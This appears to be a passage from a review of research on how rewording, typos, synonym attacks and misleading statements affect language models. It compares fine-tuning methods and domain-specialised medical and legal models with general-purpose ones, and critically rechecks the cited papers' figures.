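In these two experiments the rewording affected only the instruction. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, altered the description of the problem itself. They used nine kinds of change:

- character changes: typos, swapped letters and altered capitals
- word changes: inserted synonyms, substituted synonyms and altered word endings
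- sentence changes: translation into another language and back, and conversion to the past or future tense

Six models were fine-tuned on one clean and 13 perturbed versions of a set of 30,087 programming exercises. Two of the six are CodeLlama-7B at different numerical precisions. The test consists of 161 short Python problems, and the pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass all the checks for their problem.

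| Training | Clean pass rate | Perturbed pass rate | Absolute drop | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 19.9 points | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 4.6 points | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on perturbed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 3.1 points | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It raised the clean pass rate by 4.8 points and the perturbed pass rate by 20.1, although the training data contained no deliberately damaged examples.

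The size of that second gain is a little suspicious. Before fine-tuning, sentence changes cut StarCoderBase-1B's pass rate from 15.3% to 3.4%, almost as low as the 2.3% it scored with character changes. A change of tense should do much less harm than scrambled letters. Something common to all the perturbed prompts, such as their layout, may have confused the models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have fixed that. Some changes may also have altered the task. In one of the paper's examples, the original task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together, but the changed wording could mean that every pair must be.

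Fine-tuning on perturbed data instead of clean data lowers the pass rate on clean prompts by 1.0 point and raises it on perturbed prompts by 0.5. Perturbed data is therefore worthwhile only if about 65% or more of users' prompts contain this kind of perturbation. The absolute drop in pass rate from clean to perturbed prompts shrinks by 1.5 points, but two-thirds of that comes from the lower clean pass rate.

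The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table shows what changed when perturbed data replaced clean data.

| Model | Clean pass rate | Perturbed pass rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | −1.1 points | −0.2 points | 16.0% → 12.4% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | −1.0 | +0.2 | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| CodeGen-2B | +0.4 | +0.4 | −3.6% → −3.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | −2.4 | +3.9 | 28.3% → 11.2% |
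| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | −0.4 | +1.7 | 17.4% → 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −1.5 | −2.8 | 12.2% → 15.2% |

StarCoderBase-1B got worse on both clean and perturbed prompts, but its relative drop from clean to perturbed prompts shrank. The average gain on perturbed prompts comes entirely from the two versions of CodeLlama, since the other four models lost 0.6 points on average. Liu and colleagues trained CodeLlama for five passes at a learning rate of 0.001, and the others for two passes at 0.00002. The benefit of perturbed data could therefore depend on the model or on these training settings.

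### Character, word and sentence changes

For StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues report separate pass rates for each kind of damage.

| Training data | Clean prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Clean | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
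| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Compared with clean training, training on character changes raised the pass rate on prompts with similar changes by 1.3 points but lowered the pass rate on clean prompts by 3.4 points. Training on word changes gave a lower pass rate than clean training even on prompts with word changes (16.5% against 18.4%). Its relative drop from clean prompts to those prompts was only 3.5%, compared with 13.6% for clean training, because its pass rate on clean prompts was already so much lower.

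The choice of metric affects the paper's advice. Liu and colleagues conclude from relative drops across all six models that character changes and mixed changes are the most useful training data and that sentence changes help least. In the pass rates for this one model, sentence changes look better than character changes. Training on sentence changes lowered the clean pass rate by only 0.6 points and raised the pass rate under both character and sentence changes. Training on the mixture lowered the clean pass rate by 1.1 points and raised the pass rate under character changes by 2.3 points, but barely affected the pass rates under the other two kinds of change. One point is fewer than two problems, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

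A developer can also perturb only part of the training data. Liu and colleagues varied the perturbed share from 0% to 100% and found that 50% to 70% gave the best balance between clean pass rate and relative drop. Doubling the training set reduced the relative drop in four of the six models, but tripling it mostly brought no further benefit.

### Consistency losses

Training on damaged prompts teaches the model the right answer to each prompt separately. A consistency loss instead compares its outputs for two versions of the same input. Training minimises

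error on the correct answer + λ × (difference between the two outputs)

This has the same structure as TRADES, with a typo or a rewording in place of the PGD attack. One common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the model's probabilities for the two versions and m is their average, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for one wording and 50% for the other, the average is 70% and the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence would be zero if the two probabilities were equal, even if the answer were wrong both times, so the first term is still needed.

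A loss that compares whole outputs can overlook a small but serious change. If a typo in a medical article turns "5 mg" into "50 mg" in its summary, the two summaries are still almost identical. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, propose a method called S²R² that compares summaries in segments:

1. Split the summary at its punctuation marks and represent each segment by the average of the model's internal vectors for its words.
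2. Calculate the cost of matching segment u of the clean version with segment v of the perturbed one, cᵤᵥ = 1 − cosine similarity.
3. Find the matching T with the lowest total cost, allowing one segment to match parts of several others.
4. Calculate each segment's drift, dᵤ = Σᵥ Tᵤᵥcᵤᵥ.

For U segments, the consistency loss is

(1/U) Σ dᵤ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β dᵤ)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is high. With β = 10, three segments that each drift by 0.2 give a loss of 0.51. Drifts of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same average but give a loss of 0.61, so the segment that changed most has more influence on training.

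S²R² also restrains the size of the LoRA update. If a perturbation changes a layer's input by e, the layer's output changes by We + BAe, where W is the pretrained matrix and BA is the LoRA update. W is fixed, so fine-tuning can affect only BAe. For the matrices that control attention, the method adds a penalty of ‖B‖ × ‖A‖, which is an upper limit on the size of BA. Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

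A small update isn't necessarily robust, because BAe can also cancel part of We. In the programming experiments, the models with no update were the least robust.

### Results on biomedical summaries

Li, Wang and colleagues compared S²R² with two earlier methods, R3F and SMART, which apply consistency losses to the whole output. They fine-tuned all the models with LoRA and perturbed the source articles with typos and deletions, synonyms, and paraphrases. These are the results on PubMed, a set of biomedical articles. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. Lower numbers are better in every column.

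| Model | Method | Relative change in ROUGE-L: typos | Relative change in ROUGE-L: synonyms | Change in meaning | Combined risk | Adapter size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | R3F | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1,377 |
| T5-base | SMART | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1,001 |
| T5-base | S²R² | 32.3% | 15.9% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 774 |
| Mistral-7B | R3F | 8.9% | 5.7% | 0.52 | 0.47 | 565 |
| Mistral-7B | SMART | 8.9% | 5.9% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 462 |
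| Mistral-7B | S²R² | 8.0% | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 58 |

The combined risk is 0.8 times the change in meaning, plus 0.1 times the change in ROUGE-L and 0.1 times the share of words edited, all averaged over the three perturbations. The paper reports a combined risk of 0.44 for S²R² on Mistral-7B, tied with SMART, but its formula and figures give 0.50, the highest of the three methods on that model.

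On T5-base, S²R² kept the meaning of the summaries far more stable than the other methods did, but its ROUGE-L score changed much more. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this change reflects valid rephrasing, but that is hard to reconcile with typos changing only about 8% of the words in the summaries. More likely, the clean summaries already overlapped little with the references, so a few different words made a large relative difference. The results tables don't include clean ROUGE-L scores, so they can't show whether S²R² lost accuracy in exchange for this robustness.

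By the paper's measure, Mistral-7B's adapter was one-eighth as large with S²R² as with SMART, but its summaries changed more in meaning, so the smaller adapter did not make the model more consistent. The experiments don't separate the effect of the segment loss from that of the size penalty, and Li, Wang and colleagues leave this to future work.

S²R² had its best result when a smaller model, BART-base, was fine-tuned on news articles and tested on PubMed without further training. The model's combined risk was 0.19 with S²R², 0.33 with SMART and 0.58 with R3F. On the news articles, SMART's risk was slightly lower than S²R²'s, at 0.18 compared with 0.20.

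### Varying the prompt during training

A simpler approach is to vary the instruction during training. In PAFT (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025), ten language models write candidate prompts for a task, and a ninth of these are held back for testing. The model trains with one randomly chosen prompt for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with five sets of reasoning and reading questions. These are the averages over prompts that PAFT had not trained on:

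| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| PAFT | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

As in Choi's smaller models, ordinary fine-tuning with one prompt improved both measures, and varying the prompt improved both again. PAFT avoids the tradeoff that Liu and colleagues found, probably because a new instruction leaves the question intact, whereas a typo in the description of a programming task can remove information that the model needs. However, the comparison doesn't report how well each model does on the single prompt that the ordinary model trained on, where the ordinary model might still do better.

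Sadrieh compared several ways of using varied prompts by training four models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 unfamiliar ones. Of the ways to arrange the prompts, shuffling them all together gave the highest accuracy on three of the models, while PAFT's schedule of one prompt at a time did best on the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B.

A consistency loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence was much less dependable. It did best on Llama 3.1 8B but did worse than single-prompt training on both Qwen3 models. On the Llama models, it made outputs agree more closely across prompts for familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

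The standard deviation across prompts can also overstate the benefit of varied prompts, because changes on different questions can cancel out. Sadrieh found that averaging scores over the dataset first removes, on average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst prompt for each question. When each question was measured separately, and only questions that a model could answer with at least one prompt were counted, varied prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

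Sadrieh attributes part of the problem to conflicting gradients. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on several wordings of the same example, at least two wordings produced gradients with opposite signs for 57% of its parameters. If three wordings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4, ordinary training averages the changes to +0.33, so they almost cancel out. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest gradients, then picks the direction with the larger total, here +5 against −4, and averages only the changes in that direction, giving +2.5.

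Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards gradients at random roughly halved the variation per question on the two small models, which Sadrieh fully fine-tuned. Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy, while Qwen3-0.6B had both the highest accuracy and the lowest variation. The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, which were trained with LoRA. LoRA updates from different wordings may not line up parameter by parameter, which would make comparing their signs largely meaningless.

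### An extra training stage and synonym attacks

Fine-tuning on a related dataset before the target task can make a model easier to attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained one version of each model only on 600 examples of the target task, and another version first on 12,000 examples of a different kind of bias and then on the target task. They then attacked both versions with TextFooler and A2T, which replace the words that most affect the model's answer with synonyms.

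Averaged over all 30 pairings of model and task, the extra stage raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 76.4% and lowered accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 38.7%. The share of correct answers that the attacks overturned rose in 25 of the 30 pairings, and clean accuracy also rose in 18 of those. In a typical case, GPT-2's clean accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%.

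Turbal and colleagues report that larger models were less affected, but they trained the three largest with LoRA and the rest with full fine-tuning, so the training method could also be responsible. The pattern also has exceptions, such as RoBERTa-large on political bias, where the share of overturned answers rose from 35.5% to 47.4%.

The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments because the models had different initial training and the tests were different. Choi, Liu and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all began with models that had not yet trained on the task, and ordinary fine-tuning helped most where the model at first did poorly with many of the prompts. Both versions of Turbal and colleagues' model had already trained on the target task, so there was less for the extra stage to fix. Turbal and colleagues also used attacks that search for the most damaging synonyms,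 while the earlier experiments used random typos or paraphrases written in advance.

Adding attacked examples to the training data had mixed effects. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with and without 10% attacked examples, then tested it on all three using A2T.

| Task | Clean accuracy: without → with attacked examples | Accuracy under attack: without → with attacked examples |
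|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.9% → 69.8% | 55.0% → 52.5% |
| Political bias | 62.4% → 68.2% | 45.2% → 48.9% |
| Gender bias | 70.6% → 68.6% | 47.3% → 50.3% |

Only gender bias, the last task in the sequence, showed the usual tradeoff, with clean accuracy falling 2.0 points and accuracy under attack rising 3.0 points. On political bias, both measures improved. On hate speech, the first task, training on the attacked examples barely changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack, possibly because training on the later tasks overwrote the defence.

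## Comparisons of released domain models with general-purpose ones

A hospital that buys a language model usually can't retrain it, so it has to choose among finished products. To compare such models, researchers give a published medical model and a general-purpose one the same questions in several wordings, then measure their accuracy and flip rates (how often rewording a question changes the answer). This requires no training, so one group can test many models, but it can't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of other differences in data, training method, base model or later tuning.

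### What else differs between two released models

*RetiJev* (2026), a study of small language models for eye care, shows how much the wording of the training data can matter. It trained two models with 0.8 billion parameters to grade eye disease from written notes. Both were trained on the same cases, one using only notes in a standard format and the other also using a paraphrase of each note. The table compares them with a much larger model that had no training on the task.

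| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard notes and paraphrases | Larger model (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Paraphrased | 83.0% | 99.5% | 84.7% |
| Paraphrased by an unfamiliar language model | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The first small specialised model is more accurate than the large model on standard notes but less accurate on paraphrased ones, so comparing only these two would show a tradeoff. Comparing the second small model with the large one shows no such tradeoff. The second model was given more text per case, which may explain part of its advantage, but a buyer who knew only the small models' size and speciality could not tell them apart.

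Medical models also have different starting points. The Aloe models were fine-tuned from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that had only been through pretraining, while MediPhi was fine-tuned from a version of Phi-3.5 that could already follow instructions. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) removed the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. Average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% for the Llama version of Aloe, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% for MediPhi. Much of Aloe's fine-tuning probably taught it how to answer questions at all, so comparing it with its base model would measure more than medical specialisation.

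Comparing a medical model that lacks this general tuning with a chatbot creates the opposite problem. Meditron-7B was trained on medical papers and guidelines but not on following instructions. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), up to 99% of its answers on a dataset were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. General tuning also affects sensitivity to wording. *POSIX* (2024) found that most chat models were less sensitive than their base models to changes in a multiple-choice prompt's template, but tended to be more sensitive to other kinds of changes.

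### Checking that the reworded case is the same case

Alkaeed and colleagues reduced some of these problems by matching models by family and size. They tested nine medical and seven general-purpose models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The test set had 100 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 100 from DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each question. It expanded or introduced abbreviations, exchanged clinical and everyday terms, reordered sentences, and reworded the final question. The answer options stayed the same.

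They then checked the 2,000 rewordings in three steps:

1. Three entailment models tested whether each rewording and its original implied each other. A rewording passed if at least two of the three gave implication a probability of 85% or more both ways and found no contradiction. This left 1,776.
2. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, and a clinician independently judged whether the diagnosis, drugs, symptoms and findings were unchanged. The language models rejected 23 rewordings.
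3. The clinician reviewed those 23 and reinstated eight, leaving 1,761.

A single clinician can't show how often clinicians would disagree. MedLLaMA3 was both a judge and one of the models tested, but this can hardly have affected the results because only 15 rewordings were removed after the first step.

Two choices in the test itself matter more. To save memory, Alkaeed and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They also took each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to E. In Choi and Sadrieh's experiments, this kind of forced choice hid some sensitivity to wording. Writing out their reasoning and answers might make the models less stable, or more stable if the reasoning helped them.

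### Seven matched pairs

The table gives the accuracy of each general-purpose model and its medical counterpart on the original questions. The flip-rate columns show the medical model's rate minus the general model's, in points, so a positive number means the medical model changed its answer more often.

| General and medical model | DiagnosisQA accuracy | DiagnosisQA flip rate | MedQA accuracy | MedQA flip rate |
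|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MedQwen2.5 | 46% → 42% | +0.9 | 29% → 29% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQwen2.5 | 64% → 64% | −0.1 | 40% → 40% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQwen2.5 | 73% → 79% | −1.3 | 49% → 52% | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-Biomedical | 73% → 77% | −1.0 | 56% → 72% | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedLLaMA3.2 | 77% → 75% | +2.2 | 54% → 55% | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedLLaMA3 | 80% → 69% | +2.7 | 66% → 51% | +3.8 |
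| Mistral-7B, BioMistral | 53% → 51% | −2.2 | 38% → 36% | −0.4 |

None of the differences in flip rate on DiagnosisQA is statistically significant. On MedQA, the medical model flipped more often in six of the seven pairs, but only the 5.2-point difference for Qwen2.5-7B is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.0235). Alkaeed and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If specialisation had no effect, 14 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 28% of the time.

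The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the models are equally robust. The reported effect sizes imply a typical margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, while the flip rates are only 7% to 17%. A medical model could flip 50% more often than its general-purpose counterpart without the test detecting it.

Specialisation clearly raised accuracy on DiagnosisQA in two pairs, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The medical versions in these pairs were also more accurate on MedQA, but they flipped slightly less on DiagnosisQA and more on MedQA. Someone who tested on only one dataset could therefore report either a tradeoff or a benefit on both measures, depending on the dataset.

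Some pairs are also less informative about the effects of domain training. MedQwen2.5-3B has the same accuracy and average confidence as Qwen2.5-3B on both datasets, so its medical training may have changed the model too little for a useful comparison. MedLLaMA3 did worse than Llama 3.1 on every measure in the table, but its name suggests that it descends from Llama 3, an earlier release, so part of the gap may come from the older base model.

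The kind of rewording mattered in both groups of models. Changing how the question was asked often caused the most flips, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones was also disruptive, particularly on MedQA. Using abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice generally caused fewer flips.

### A more accurate model that looks less stable

Qwen3-8B and its biomedical version come closest to showing a tradeoff. On MedQA, the biomedical version was 72% accurate, compared with 56% for the general model. Its worst-case instability, the share of questions a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another, was also higher, at 37% compared with 32%.

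Most of that loss disappears without compression. When Alkaeed and colleagues ran both models at full 16-bit precision, instability was 31% for the general model and 32% for the biomedical one. The order of the flip rates reversed, with 14% for the general model and 12% for the biomedical one. The 4-bit format had apparently made the biomedical model less stable, so the original comparison reflected the effects of compression as well as specialisation.

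Even the compressed biomedical model may be the better choice for a hospital that worries about awkward wording. Instability includes questions that rewording changes from wrong to right, as well as from right to wrong. If each model got half of its unstable questions right in the original wording, the general model would be right in every wording on 40% of questions (56 − 16) and the compressed biomedical model on 53.5% (72 − 18.5). The paper doesn't report this worst-case accuracy, and a different split would change the figures.

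Compression can also hide a difference between models. On DiagnosisQA at full precision, Llama 3.1 flipped 3% of its answers and MedLLaMA3 flipped 10%, a gap of 7 points, compared with 2.7 after compression. The 7-point gap is about three standard errors if the two models' flips are unrelated, which would normally count as significant, but the significance tests cover only the compressed models.

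Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability on MedQA of all 16 compressed models, at 15%. But it answered only 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it had few right answers to lose. Its flip rate, which also counts changes between wrong answers, was 11%, compared with 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Other comparisons of clinical models

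An earlier study, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024), was more negative about specialised models, describing the clinical models it tested as especially brittle. It paired three clinical models with general counterparts: Asclepius with Llama 2 7B, Clinical Camel with Llama 2 13B, and MedAlpaca with Alpaca. Twelve medical professionals wrote instructions for 16 tasks on real patient notes, such as predicting death in hospital or listing a patient's drugs.

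Their results by model are more varied. Clinical Camel could beat its general counterpart at extracting information with the best instruction but did much worse with the worst. Asclepius seemed to vary least of all the models on extraction tasks, and Alpaca was the only general model that didn't outperform its clinical counterpart. These experiments varied the instruction but not the patient's notes, whereas Alkaeed and colleagues reworded the case itself, so the two studies could both be right even if their results differ.

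Two comparisons of a different design give little support to a general tradeoff. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that MedGemma was about as accurate as general Gemma models of the same size, and that rephrasing the questions made little difference to most models. *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, were better than clinical ones at matching a reworded description of a diagnosis to the original. That task has no version without rewording, so it can't show whether the clinical models had gained accuracy in exchange for robustness.

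The choice of medical model can matter more than whether a model is medical. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions. Of the six models they tested, MedGemma 27B was the most accurate, at 87.1%, and changed its answer least often, in 16.0% of comparisons. OpenBioLLM 8B, the other medical model, changed its answer most often. The test included neither model's general-purpose counterpart, and the two models differ greatly in size. Some additions conflicted with the case, such as a 45-year-old patient introduced before a question about a newborn, so not every changed answer was a mistake.

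In June 2026, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* compared the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with the domain models BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 medical examination questions. Only Llama 3 and BioLlama3 are close to a matched pair of general-purpose and domain models. The table shows the drop in two measures of similarity to the reference answer.

| Perturbation and measure | Llama 3 | BioLlama3 |
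|---|---|---|
| Changed words, BERTScore | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Changed words, sentence similarity | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Changed sentence structure, BERTScore | 4.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Changed sentence structure, sentence similarity | 2.8 points | 8.0 points |

Alkaeed concludes that BioLlama3 was the most robust model, but BioLlama3 lost more than Llama 3 in three of these four comparisons. An answer that names the wrong disease can also be very similar to the right one. The study gives no clear accuracy figure, because it defines response rate as the share of valid responses but elsewhere counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure on that measure. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT add little evidence, because such models encode text and normally need further training to answer questions, and the study used all five models without fine-tuning.

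Sadanandan and Behzadan report flip rates on X-rays of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured both rates on the 500 questions that caused the most flips across models, so the rates can't be compared with a medical model's average over a full dataset.

### False claims and misleading opinions

Rewording a question keeps its information the same, but real questions can also include false information. Zhao and Yang's *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (July 2026) compared the two kinds of change. They either replaced medical terms with everyday ones or added a false health claim with a warning that the evidence didn't support it. They tested only general-purpose models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano), so the results can't show the effect of medical fine-tuning.

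| Task | Change in accuracy with a false claim | Change with everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about biomedical research | −5.8 points | −1.5 points |
| MedQA | −3.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Opinions about vaccines in tweets | −12.3 points | −0.5 points |
| *Average* | −7.2 points | −1.4 points |

False claims hurt performance more than everyday terms did on all three tasks, but much of the difference comes from the vaccine tweets, and on MedQA it was only about one point. The everyday terms may also have been a mild test, because Zhao and Yang replaced only selected terms from a fixed vocabulary, while the rewordings by Alkaeed and colleagues could change the whole question. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals before and after adding a false claim don't overlap, but in their results this is true only of Mistral-7B.

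Among these four models, those with higher clean accuracy did not consistently have larger losses. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate and lost the least to false claims (2.4 points), while Mistral was the least accurate and lost the most (12.4 points).

In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the legal model Farui and four general-purpose models on 3,323 Chinese criminal cases, asking each model to read the facts and choose the crime from four similar ones. In one test, they replaced legal terms with synonyms approved by legal experts. In another, they added a sentence in which a person with legal expertise named the wrong crime.

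| Model | Original cases | Legal synonyms | Wrong expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farui (legal) | 84.9% | 80.3% | 55.5% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 68.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 61.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 62.3% | 47.8% |

Hu, Liu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones. Farui, a legal model, did lose the least accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, but its loss of 4.6 points was close to GPT-3.5's 4.8. Inserting an expert's opinion lowered Farui's accuracy by 29.4 points, almost twice Baichuan2's loss, and left it less accurate than Baichuan2. The paper's results call this expert a judge, but the inserted sentence listed under that label mentions a lawyer, so it isn't certain which of the two appeared in the test.

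Farui alone can't represent all legal models. None of the general-purpose models is its base model, so its higher accuracy and its susceptibility to expert opinion could both come from legal training or from differences unrelated to law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) also studies misleading legal sources, but it compares law with medicine using only general-purpose models.

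The evidence from finance also lacks a comparison between a domain model and its general-purpose counterpart. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) gave models misspelled or incomplete questions and documents damaged by scanning, and scored each answer by its worst result. Palmyra-Fin, a financial model, scored 0.83, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash and lower than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which scored 0.89.

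All of these tests measure whether a model answers correctly. Fine-tuning on specialised data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accidental Vulnerability*.
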